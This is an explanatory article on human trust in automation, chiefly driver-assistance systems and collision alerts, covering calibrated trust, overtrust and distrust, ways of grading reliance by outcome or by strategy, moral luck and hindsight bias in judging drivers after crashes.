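# Appropriate trust, overtrust and distrust in alerts and automated driving, judged in hindsight

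## What do appropriate trust, overtrust and distrust mean?

Trust in automation is the attitude people hold towards devices that sense, decide or act for them, such as a collision warning, an autopilot or a car that steers itself. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, examine this attitude and how it affects what people do. They commonly call trust appropriate when it matches what the device can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See on which many later studies build, describes harm from both overtrust and distrust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system and failed to step in while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Paper-mill operators distrusted automated controllers and rejected them, which reduced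 the benefits.

A forward collision warning measures the distance and closing speed to whatever is ahead, and beeps when a crash looks likely. Suppose a driver hears the beep as she rounds a bend and doesn't brake. If a metal road sign at that bend has set off the beep most mornings this month, her passenger may say she trusts the warning about as much as it deserves. If the device has hardly ever been wrong, the passenger will more likely say she distrusts it. And if she didn't brake because she expected the car to brake by itself after the beep, but the car has no automatic brake, the passenger will say she overtrusts the car. She does the same thing in all three cases, which differ in the device's capability or her opinion of it, and the passenger can't see either by watching her.

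### Attitude and behaviour

*Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) reports that Lee and See's definition of trust is the one most widely adopted by researchers on automated vehicles. They define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Vulnerability matters because people can cooperate without any trust when they have nothing to lose, a point Peters and Visser (2023) take from earlier work on organisations in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*. For example, a driver trying out cruise control on an empty test track hardly needs to trust it.

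Earlier authors had variously used "trust" to mean an expectation, a willingness to put oneself at risk, or the state of being at risk. Lee and See separate these meanings with a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs feed attitudes, attitudes feed intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, suppose a driver is using adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the vehicle in front. She believes that it has slowed smoothly behind every lorry so far, so she feels comfortable leaving the gap to it, and this attitude is her trust. She intends to keep it on until her exit, so she keeps her feet off the pedals, and this behaviour is her reliance.

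Other things can also keep people from relying on automation they trust. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or for whom switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also matters. In experiments by Lee and Moray, which Peters and Visser cite, operators left the automation off when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. So a skilled driver who turns off her lane keeping may still trust it quite a lot.

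*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment, from 1994, in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system. The information brought users' confidence closer to the system's real reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Measuring only whether users took the advice would have missed the change in their confidence. Mehrotra and colleagues also found that researchers still confuse appropriate trust with appropriate reliance.

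### Trust plotted against capability

Lee and See explain appropriate trust with a graph. Capability runs along the horizontal axis and trust up the vertical one. On the diagonal, trust equals capability, and the person's trust is well calibrated. The area above the diagonal is overtrust and the area below it is distrust. If *T* stands for trust and *C* for capability, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the three cases are:

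- *T* = *C*: calibrated trust
- *T* > *C*: overtrust
- *T* < *C*: distrust

A lane-keeping system that stays in its lane on 70 of every 100 bends of a certain kind has a capability of 0.7 there. A driver who expects 95 successes overtrusts it, and one who expects 40 distrusts it. (Lee and See's graph has no units, and putting an attitude and a success rate on one scale is a measurement problem in its own right.)

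High trust in a very capable system is therefore appropriate rather than overtrust. Calibrated trust can also become distrust without the driver changing her mind, if a software update improves the car. Lee and See also cite evidence against equating a trusting character with overtrust. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman gave people a questionnaire on their tendency to be complacent about automation and then had them monitor an automated system of constant reliability. Those with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for the others. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to circumstances, but they offer this as an idea to investigate.

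A single point on the graph can hide variation in trust and capability, so Lee and See add three more terms. One is resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates higher capability from lower. Suppose lane keeping succeeds on 95% of bends on a dry motorway and on 50% of bends on a wet road with worn paint, and a driver's trust is 0.75 on the first road and 0.70 on the second. If she drives equally on both, her average trust and the average capability are both 0.725, so her calibration looks perfect. But she distrusts the system by 0.20 on the motorway and overtrusts it by 0.20 on the wet road, and these errors cancel in the average, which hides her poor resolution.

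Functional specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions and modes. A driver with high functional specificity may let the cruise control keep the distance to the car ahead but keep both hands on the wheel, because she trusts the automated steering less. A driver with low functional specificity applies one opinion, such as "the car is good", to every function. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows changes in capability over time. When low sun dazzles the camera for ten minutes, a driver with high temporal specificity trusts the lane keeping less until the glare passes. A driver whose trust reflects only the past year's average performance trusts it as much as before.

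Some definitions of appropriate trust require more than a match between trust and capability. Peters and Visser list one that defines it as the user's ability to know when to trust a system's recommendations and when not to, which includes something like resolution and specificity. They use "overtrust" for relying on a system that was wrong. That judgment depends on the outcome, so it raises the question of whether the trust was warranted beforehand. Mehrotra and colleagues found no single definition across the field. From here on, "appropriate trust" means trust that matches a system's capability, which is Lee and See's definition and the simplest.

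### Misuse, disuse and the wrong diagnosis

The graph also shows that overtrust may lead to misuse and distrust to disuse. Both terms come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 divided people's dealings with automation into four kinds. Use is choosing to switch it on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task with too little thought for how people will then perform. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and trace them to designers who choose an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the hazard is. As the chain of beliefs and intentions would suggest, an attitude doesn't always lead to the matching behaviour. For example, a driver who overtrusts her lane keeping system but never turns it on isn't misusing it.

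In *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (2011), Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba, treats overtrust and over-reliance as two separate mistakes, though many writers use the terms as synonyms. A driver who overtrusts a system makes a wrong diagnosis, concluding that the system is trustworthy when it is not. If the driver then depends on the system because of that diagnosis, this wrong choice of action is over-reliance.

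The diagnosis can go wrong along several dimensions of trust, which Inagaki takes from Lee and Moray. Performance is what the system does and how consistently; process is how it works; purpose is what its designers meant it for. Inagaki (2016), in *Human-Machine Collaborations for Sensible Automated Driving*, gives a driving example of each:

- **Performance.** A driver reasons that the steering system has worked perfectly so far and will do so anywhere. At an intersection it loses the lane markings and the car enters the oncoming lane.
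- **Process.** A driver has no idea how the steering system finds the lane and thinks that this does not matter. Another vehicle cuts in, the system loses the markings, and the steering becomes unstable.
- **Purpose.** A driver sees a car cutting in and notices that the cruise control is not slowing down. She cannot see why, and assumes that it must have a good reason.

Lee and Moray's fourth dimension, foundation, means that the system conforms to natural laws and the social order. Inagaki set it aside in 2011 because driver assistance usually satisfies it. By 2016 there was also an example for foundation, in which a car followed the vehicle ahead into a traffic jam and got stuck in the middle of an intersection because its driver assumed that cruise control obeys traffic rules.

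How easily a driver reaches a sound diagnosis depends on how often she sees the system at work. Inagaki contrasts adaptive cruise control with emergency braking, which warns the driver of an imminent collision and then brakes if she is late. She sees cruise control working every day and soon forms an understanding of what it does. The danger is a new situation that resembles familiar ones but differs in an important detail. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes a road study by Beggiato and colleagues that shows how quickly this understanding settles. Fifteen drivers new to adaptive cruise control read the manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Limitations that they had read about but never encountered on the road dropped out of their understanding of the system. *Trust in automated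 vehicles* concludes that experience is better measured by the number of different situations a driver has met than by kilometres driven.

Drivers have almost no chance to watch emergency braking work, and most have only a dealer's word that it does. Inagaki thinks they may find it hard to develop much trust in it, though he grants that people sometimes overtrust things without any evidence. He doubts that even drivers who overtrusted emergency braking would stake their lives on it by over-relying on it. It lasts only a few seconds, which is too short for them to put the freed attention to use or to intervene if the brake does not behave as expected. With cruise control, drivers can stretch their legs or think about the route, and they can usually override the system if it does not do what they want.

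Regulators in Japan were more worried that drivers would stop paying attention to traffic, so they allowed such systems to soften crashes but not prevent them. Inagaki's argument has a gap here, because Inagaki counts only the seconds when the brake is acting. A driver who glances at her phone throughout the journey because she trusts the car to catch a lapse gains something on every trip. Inagaki's Tsukuba colleague Itoh, in *Toward overtrust-free advanced driver assistance systems*, cites earlier research on this kind of riskier driving among people who trust a system strongly.

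Itoh also puts the diagnosis into mathematics, and the result complicates Lee and See's graph. Trustworthiness is the chance that the system succeeds, averaged over the situations for which its designers built it:

*T*d = Σ *P*d(*A* | *s*i) × *P*d(*s*i)

Here *s*i is one such situation, *P*d(*s*i) is how often it arises, and *P*d(*A* | *s*i) is the chance that the system then does its job. Itoh imagines a cruise control that can brake at up to 0.25 G, a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. Half of all situations need braking of no more than 0.05 G, three in ten need between 0.05 and 0.15 G, and two in ten need between 0.15 and 0.25 G. The system always succeeds in the first two groups and nine times in ten in the third. Its trustworthiness is therefore 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.98.

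The driver's trust, *T*h, has the same form but uses her own list of situations and her own estimates. Suppose she thinks that the system can brake only up to about 0.2 G and has never seen it fail within that range. Her trust is 1.0, which is more than 0.98 and therefore just above the diagonal. Itoh denies that this is overtrust, because the driver underestimates how hard the system can brake. Instead of comparing the overall values, Itoh proposes three conditions, any one of which is enough for overtrust. The driver may think the system is more reliable in a given situation than it is. She may expect it to work in situations beyond its design, for example when only braking harder than 0.25 G will avoid a crash. Or she may misunderstand its function, for example by expecting it to stop for a stationary queue. Conventional cruise control of that period ignored stationary objects because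 its laser radar could not tell the reflectors on a stopped car from those on a guardrail.

Itoh looked for these mistakes in a driving simulator. Twelve drivers used a cruise control that never malfunctioned. They knew that its braking had a limit but not what the limit was, and nobody told them how it treated stopped vehicles. In 84 trials the car ahead braked at 0.35 G, more than the system could match, and three drivers crashed once each. In other trials the car ahead changed lanes and exposed a standing queue. There were no crashes in the 24 queue trials with short drives, and one in the 12 that followed a 20-minute drive. Video showed that all four drivers who crashed were awake, undistracted and looking at the road, so drivers can overtrust a system while paying attention. The study is weak evidence of how often overtrust happens in traffic, because there were only four crashes and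 Itoh had deliberately left out any alert at maximum braking, which real cars may provide.

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues argue that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe what went wrong. When an operator misses a danger because the computer raised no alarm, the term implies that the operator was at fault, and organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause. The four drivers in Itoh's simulator illustrate this. A lecture on vigilance would not have helped them, because they were already vigilant and lacked only a number and a fact about stopped cars.

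### Distrust, undertrust and suspicion

Lee and See use "distrust" to mean that a driver trusts the system less than it deserves. *Trust in automated vehicles* treats "undertrust" as a synonym and places it at the opposite end of a continuum from overtrust. In ordinary English, "distrust" is stronger, because someone who distrusts a salesman not only lacks confidence in him but also watches for signs that he is cheating her. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), an analysis of Reddit discussions, uses the word in this sense, to mean active suspicion and the expectation of harm.

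Peters and Visser defend separating trust from distrust with a 1998 account by Lewicki, McAllister and Bies, in which low trust is the absence of hope and confidence, while high distrust is the presence of wariness and vigilance. A person can therefore have high trust and high distrust at once, like a driver who uses cruise control every day but holds a foot over the brake whenever someone merges.

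The evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes is suggestive at best. The most common questionnaire on trust in automation has 12 items, five of which measure distrust, and researchers often reverse the scores of those five and add up all 12. Spain and colleagues analysed the answers and found support for two related factors instead of one scale. But negatively worded questions tend to cluster simply because of their wording, so this does not settle the matter. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) adds brain-imaging work that links trust to areas involved in reward and prediction, and distrust to areas involved in intense emotion and fear of loss. But two feelings can be linked to different brain areas and still be opposites, with one falling as the other rises. Peters and Visser themselves report a complaint from organisational psychology that much of the literature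 treating trust and distrust as two dimensions repeats common sense without testing it.

Their practical argument is better. Lowering trust across the board makes people rely less on a system both when it is right and when it is wrong. Preventing overtrust requires the ability to spot reasons not to rely on the system, which they say comes from a healthy dose of distrust. However, Lee and See's terms can cover much of this. A driver whose trust has high resolution and specificity already trusts the steering less on the bend with the worn paint and no less elsewhere. The stronger sense of distrust also fits some machines badly. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* includes deception, dishonesty and malevolence among the dimensions of distrust, but few people would suspect these in a parking sensor.

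From here on, "distrust" means trust that falls short of a system's capability, as Lee and See define it, and "active suspicion" is a separate term. By this definition, a driver who expects nothing from a worthless alarm does not distrust it, because her low trust matches the alarm's capability. Some writers call this case "warranted distrust".

### The driver's job and the alert's four results

To judge how far she may depend on a car, a driver needs to know both what it can do and which part of the driving is still her job. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation in levels. Inagaki's 2016 account describes the human role at each of the three levels that matter most here.

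| Level | Who steers, brakes and accelerates | Who watches the road | What the human must do at the system's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The system | The driver, all the time | Take over at any moment, with or without a request |
| 3 | The system | The system | Take over on request, after a certain time buffer |
| 4 | The system | The system | Nothing; if nobody takes over, the car brings itself to a minimal-risk condition |

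At Level 2, reading a message on a clear motorway is a lapse however well the car steers, because watching the road is the driver's task. At Level 3 she no longer has to watch, but she must stay able to respond. Level 4 removes that duty too. The border between Levels 3 and 4 confused enough people that SAE and the International Organization for Standardization clarified it in a joint revision. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) announced the change.

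Level 2 is more demanding for drivers than its low number suggests. Inagaki calls the monitoring boring, because a reliable system seldom fails, and the intervention hard, because the driver must decide at once with too little information. A car can have many abilities and still be Level 2. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Mercedes-Benz is introducing a point-to-point system in selected California cities in December 2026. The company offers it as driver assistance, so the driver must still supervise it.

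Collision warnings fall outside these levels of driving automation. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes systems that only inform or warn, because they do none of the driving and don't change the driver's role. Alerts are instead classified by whether a hazard was present and whether the alert sounded. An alert when there is a hazard is a hit, a hazard without an alert is a miss, an alert without a hazard is a false alarm, and the absence of both is a correct rejection.

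These four words describe only the alert's performance. A driver can still ignore a hit or brake for a false alarm. Compliance means acting on an alert when it sounds. Reliance on silence means assuming that all is well because nothing has sounded, and the alert literature, following Meyer, often calls this simply "reliance". Inagaki counts it as over-reliance when the driver wrongly supposes that the system will always sound if there is danger. Reliance on silence is also harder to check than compliance. A driver who hears a beep can look for the hazard, but one who hears nothing at a crossing where buildings block the view cannot tell whether the road is empty or the warning system has stopped working.

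## Does a bad outcome show that trusting the system was a mistake?

Suppose the driver at that crossing hears no warning and pulls out, and a van from behind the buildings hits her car. People will probably say that she trusted the system too much. If the road had been empty, nobody would have said so, even though she would have known and done the same things. The crash alone therefore can't settle whether her trust was a mistake. It can be evidence, but its strength depends on what "mistake" means and on what else people know about the system.

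### Grading by whether the system was right

Many researchers grade reliance with a simple table.

| | The person accepts the system's verdict | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The system was right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The system was wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance, because nobody can classify the reliance until the true answer is known. At the crossing, the system's silence amounts to a verdict of "no hazard", and the driver accepts it by pulling out. She has over-relied if a van is coming and relied appropriately if the road is empty.

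"Outcome" here means whether the system was right, not whether anyone was harmed. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) imagine a hiker at a fork in thick fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. A decision tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. By the table, the hiker's reliance is appropriate. If the van brakes in time at the crossing and nobody is hurt, the driver has still over-relied.

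The table also assumes that the person relied on the system. The driver may have looked both ways, judged the road clear herself, and been ready to pull out with or without a warning system. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance can't be inferred when a person's first decision matches the system's advice. Experimenters can get around this by recording the person's decisions before and after the advice. A driver's first judgment usually leaves no record, so an investigator who knows only that the system gave no warning and the car pulled out can't tell whether the driver relied on the lack of a warning.

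Researchers disagree about the labels even when both decisions are on record. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, compares several schemes. Giving up a wrong answer for correct advice counts as "appropriate reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

Fok and Weld have two objections to grading by outcome. First, the grade can't guide a person's decision because it depends on a result they don't have yet. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the patient then has an unlucky result. Second, identical cases can get opposite grades. They imagine two loan applications with exactly the same details, where a system advises both times that the borrower is unlikely to default. One borrower repays and the other defaults. A loan officer who accepted the advice both times would be graded as relying appropriately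 once and over-relying once, even though she had no way to tell the applications apart.

They add an example with numbers. A person who has been right 60% of the time gets advice from a system that has been right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure and takes the advice, she is doing the sensible thing, but in the one case in 100,000 where the system errs, outcome grading makes her choice inappropriate. The example can be pushed further, to cases where she has an opinion and it differs from the system's. Suppose there are only two possible answers and her errors are unrelated to the system's. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the chance that the system is right when they disagree is:

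(0.99999 × 0.4) / (0.99999 × 0.4 + 0.00001 × 0.6) ≈ 0.999985

Overruling the system would give her the correct answer in only about 15 of every million disagreements.

Grading people on outcomes over many decisions evens out luck, but the resulting rate of appropriate reliance may measure something other than judgment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI's advice was right on 75% of trials. Appropriate reliance was 61.8% among people who saw only the overall advice and 66.9% among those who also saw explanations and a breakdown of the advice. The second group was no better at telling good advice from bad, but followed it more often, which raises the score when most of the advice is right. Someone who accepted every piece of advice without reading it would have scored 75%, well above the average in any of the experiment's conditions.

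Someone can also score perfectly and still get poor results. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who classify images with a system that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations let them see when it is right. Both accept its correct answers and classify the other images themselves, Avery with 80% accuracy and Blake with 50%. By the table, their reliance is almost flawless. But Avery gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the images right, and Blake only 55%.

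### Grading by what one could expect

Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which a person relies appropriately if she accepts the system's advice when the system can be expected to do better than she would, and rejects it otherwise. By this standard, the person with the 99.999% adviser relied appropriately even on the day it was wrong, and the loan officer's reliance is judged the same way on both applications.

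The standard is incomplete until someone says what information the expectation should use, a question Fok and Weld also raise. Suppose a car's warning system detects 97 of every 100 pedestrians in time, and the driver would spot 95 without it. In low sun, the system detects 80 and the driver would spot 90. One evening she drives into low sun and relies on the system to watch for pedestrians, and it misses a man stepping off the kerb. She was right to rely on it if we consider only its overall record, but she over-relied if we also take the sun into account. She could have done that herself only if she knew how low sun affects the camera. If she didn't know, but a page of the manual explains it, the verdict depends on whether she should have read that page.

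Fok and Weld think the features of the case are worth considering. A person who goes only by the overall record always defers to the same party, so the person and the system together can never outperform the better of the two. Their example is a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can err in snowy landscapes, where experienced photographers override it. The content of the advice can also help a person decide whether to rely on it. If a system very rarely gives a false alarm but sometimes misses things, a person can accept its alarms and check for herself when it is silent, which would have helped at the crossing. Fok and Weld think explanations rarely help unless they let the person check the answer, as a path drawn through a maze does.

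Their list omits what the person could have found out, but a judge needs to include it. Otherwise, the less a driver learned about her car, the more of her reliance would count as appropriate. But if a judge counts everything that anyone could have discovered, for instance by taking the camera apart that morning, the judge is again grading the outcome instead of the strategy, because with enough information the failure was predictable. A workable limit is what she could have learned with effort in proportion to the danger, which would include the manual and the dashboard warning lights but not the inside of the camera.

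Trust has to be judged by the expectation that the information justifies, whatever the driver happened to believe. Fok and Weld concede that people who misjudge their own accuracy relative to the system's may do worse by following their estimates. If a driver's own expectation were enough, every driver who overtrusted her car and acted on that trust would count as having trusted it appropriately.

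Fok and Weld's rule has two further limits on the road. It compares only how often each party is right, but a missed pedestrian does far more harm than a needless glance. It also offers only a choice between accepting and rejecting, when a driver can often do something else, such as watching the road herself with the warning as a backup. Benk and Sokol make this second point about their hiker, who could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone more experienced. Good advice on which path was shorter did not settle whether the hiker should have been choosing a path at all. Benk and Sokol admit that it is hard to persuade people to judge the process instead of the result, because most would find it absurd to call the choice successful after a head injury.

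### Warranted trust

Strategy grading judges what a person did, whereas Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, propose a test for the trust itself. They call a system trustworthy if it can keep a particular "contract", such as staying in its lane on a well-marked motorway. Trust is warranted if this trustworthiness causes it. The test is to imagine making the system better or worse and ask whether the person's trust would change.

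Their example of trust that fails the test is a user who trusts an AI model because it has a polished interface. Polished interfaces and good models often go together because a large budget pays for both, so the model may well be good. But if someone made the model's predictions worse and left the interface alone, the user would trust it as much as before. Similarly, a driver who trusts her car because its display looks expensive could drive it for ten years without trouble if the car happens to be excellent. Her trust might even fall exactly on the diagonal of Lee and See's graph, but only by luck.

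Jacovi and colleagues turn the idea into an experiment in which researchers measure a person's trust, change the system's real trustworthiness, and measure the trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. Suppose a driver in a simulator starts with a trust of 0.9 in a lane-keeping system that succeeds on 90% of bends. The experimenters cut the success rate to 60% and let her drive for an hour. If her trust falls to 0.65, most of it depended on what the car could do, but if it stays at 0.9, it came from something other than the car's performance.

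Some authors use "calibrated" to mean warranted, but trust can be warranted without being calibrated. A driver whose trust rises and falls with the car's performance, but is always 0.2 too high, passes the causal test for warranted trust and still overtrusts the car. The test is also hard to apply after an accident. An investigator can't rerun the driver's last year with a worse car, so has to use evidence of what her trust was based on, such as what she had read and where she had driven.

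### Good grounds and bad luck

Trust is well-founded here if it is justified by what the person knew or could readily have found out. The outcome can therefore be good or bad whether or not the trust was well-founded.

| | Nothing goes wrong | The car hits the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-founded trust** | A driver has read the manual and used lane keeping for a year on dry, freshly painted motorways. She uses it on another such road and watches the traffic. It holds the lane. | The same driver does the same on the same road. A connector in the steering unit has cracked without triggering a warning light, and the car swerves before she can react. |
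| **Ill-founded trust** | A driver trusts lane keeping because the display looks expensive. She uses it on a wet road with worn paint, and it happens to hold the lane. | The same driver does the same on the same road. This time the camera loses the markings, and the car drifts off. |

The driver with the cracked connector had good reasons to believe the car would hold its lane, but the belief was false. Philosophers have long accepted that a justified belief can be false. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, starts from this point and then describes cases in which a justified belief is true only by luck. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket, so his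 belief is true and justified but isn't knowledge.

Good results can mislead people about a system, just as bad ones can. Suppose a driver's collision warning has worked well for years, so she believes she will hear a beep if the car ahead stops. One morning the warning's radar has failed, but when the car ahead stops, a faulty parking sensor happens to set off an identical beep, and she brakes in time. Her belief came true, but the collision warning did not produce the beep.

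*The Ethics of Belief* (Clifford, 1877) describes a case similar to the lucky driver on the wet road, in which people accuse others on bad evidence. Clifford argues that even if the accusation later proved true, the accusers would be just as guilty ("they would only be not found out"), because they had no right to believe it on the evidence they had.

Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, questions whether guilt is independent of results. He considers a truck driver who runs over a child. If the driver is entirely without fault, he will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself for. If he had neglected to have his brakes checked, and this contributed to the death, he will blame himself for the death, though he would have blamed himself only slightly for the same negligence if no child had run out. This difference conflicts with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*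 (2004) calls the Control Principle, that people can be morally assessed only to the extent that what they are assessed for depends on factors under their control. Nagel grants that one can assess a decision by what the person could have known at the time, but thinks this is "not the end of the story", because how things turn out determines what the person has done. He sees no satisfactory solution to the conflict.

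Hartman argues in *Accepting Moral Luck* that if two drivers are equally reckless and one kills a pedestrian, that driver is more blameworthy. Zimmerman, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes how much a person is responsible for from how responsible she is. On his view, the driver who kills is responsible for a death as well as for reckless driving, but both drivers are equally blameworthy.

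Deciding whether a driver overtrusted a car doesn't require settling this dispute. Suppose two drivers with the same trust in identical cars ignore the same worn paint, and only one of them hits someone. If Hartman is right, that driver may deserve more blame, but she can't have overtrusted her car more than the other driver did, because overtrust is the gap between trust and capability, and the gap was the same for both.

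Bernard Williams's *Moral Luck* (1976), which prompted Nagel's paper of the same name, makes a distinction that is more useful for machines. Williams imagines a painter, Gauguin, who abandons his family for his art without knowing whether he has the talent. If an injury on the way to Tahiti stops him painting, his choice was for nothing, but he never finds out whether it was wrong. Only failure as a painter would show that. Similarly, if a rock falls on a car while the lane keeping is steering, the result may be dreadful, but it isn't evidence about whether the driver was right to trust the lane keeping. If the car leaves its lane, the outcome does bear on her trust, because the system failed at what she trusted it to do.

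Williams also claims that only later success can justify Gauguin's choice. This claim fits cars less well because Gauguin had no way to check his talent in advance, whereas a driver can usually check a record of what the system has done.

### What one failure is evidence of

The argument for considering outcomes is that they carry information. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) is mainly about people who give outcomes too much weight, but it describes two legitimate uses. A judge with no better source can use an outcome to infer something about what the decision-maker knew. People can also learn from outcomes about the probabilities in similar situations.

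Suppose that one in ten drivers relies on a system carelessly, that careless reliance ends in a crash on 2 trips in 1,000, and that careful reliance does so on 1 in 1,000. If all drivers make equally many trips, the chance that a driver who has crashed was careless is:

(0.1 × 0.002) / (0.1 × 0.002 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.18

The crash is evidence of carelessness, since it raises the probability from 10% to 18%, but the driver is still more than four times as likely to have been careful as careless. Once the judge knows everything relevant that the driver knew, the crash gives no further evidence about the quality of the decision.

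Hershey and Baron later argued that research on judgment by outcomes had failed to show that it is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their argument rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning from "if A, then B" and "B" to "A". This reasoning is invalid as a deduction, but as the example shows, the probabilistic version is sound when used to conclude only that carelessness has become more likely. It doesn't justify concluding that the driver must have been careless.

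Baron and Hershey use a deck of cards to explain when people can learn about probabilities from outcomes. Someone who doesn't know what proportion of the cards is red learns something from each draw, unlike someone who knows the deck is an ordinary one and puts each card back. A driver usually doesn't know her car's exact success rate, so she can learn something from each outcome.

A simple way to calculate what she should learn is to start from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the first trial. If the trials are independent and the rate is constant, then after *s* successes and *f* failures the estimated success rate is:

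(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

| Record so far | Estimated success rate | Estimate after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 9 successes | 10/11 ≈ 0.909 | 10/12 ≈ 0.833 |
| 999 successes | 1000/1001 ≈ 0.9990 | 1000/1002 ≈ 0.9980 |

One failure lowers the estimated chance of success by about 0.076 after a short record, but by only 0.001 after a long one. Judged by the success rate, a driver who gives up on a system after a single failure in 1,000 trials is overreacting. But the estimated chance of failure nearly doubles in both cases, from 0.091 to 0.167 after the short record and from 0.0010 to 0.0020 after the long one. Where a failure could kill someone, a doubled risk may be a good reason to change how she uses the system, even if she still expects it to work almost every time.

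She should now base her trust in the system on the lower estimate, but that doesn't mean she trusted it too much before, because 0.9990 was the right estimate from the record she had. A system with a true success rate of 0.999 will still fail eventually, and a driver whose trust is 0.999 is perfectly calibrated even when it does.

The calculation also depends on which trials belong in the same record. Suppose 990 of the 999 successes were on clearly marked roads, and the other 9 successes and the failure were on roads with worn paint. If the driver keeps separate records, her estimate for marked roads stays at 991/992, or about 0.999, while her estimate for worn paint falls from 0.909 to 0.833. If she trusted the system at 0.999 on worn paint before the failure, she trusted it more than nine trials could justify. That would have been a mistake even if the car had stayed in its lane.

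## How does knowing the outcome change the judge's verdict?

Someone who judges the driver after a crash on worn paint must decide how much trust her nine successful trials justified, while already knowing the outcome. This knowledge can distort the verdict in two ways. The judge may show hindsight bias by overestimating how likely the failure looked beforehand, and think that anyone could have seen the camera would lose those markings. Or the judge may get the probability right but still rate the decision as worse because the car crashed, which is outcome bias. Strategy grading excludes luck from the verdict only if the judge avoids both biases.

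### Hindsight bias

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe the bias as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that people felt before an event. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which appeared in 1975. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war with the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group learned nothing about how the event had ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence presenting one of the outcomes as the true one, so three of these groups read a false ending. These are the average estimates from one run, with 20 students in each group:

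| Outcome of the war | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events. The reported outcome seemed more likely in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Knowing the outcome also changed how important students thought each fact was, on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" averaged 5.78 among those who read of a British victory and 4.11 among those who read of a Gurka victory. Knowing about a crash may likewise make worn paint seem more important, though it was one of many things the driver could see that morning.

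These results alone don't prove that anyone made a mistake. As Fischhoff accepts, the result of a war is evidence about the two armies, so a reader who learns it may be right to raise an estimate. Two further experiments deal with this objection. In one, students read an ending but had to answer as they would have without it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't read an ending. In the other, students guessed what uninformed students elsewhere had answered, and those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who hadn't. Judging what a driver could have expected is much the same task. If uninformed people would give the camera a 10% chance of losing the markings, a shift of nine points would nearly double the risk she seems to have accepted.

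Fischhoff's preferred explanation is that people immediately fit the outcome into everything else they know about the event, without noticing. They may instead reason backwards from the outcome, which hides the other ways things could have gone. Solving a maze from the exit similarly hides the wrong turns someone could take from the entrance.

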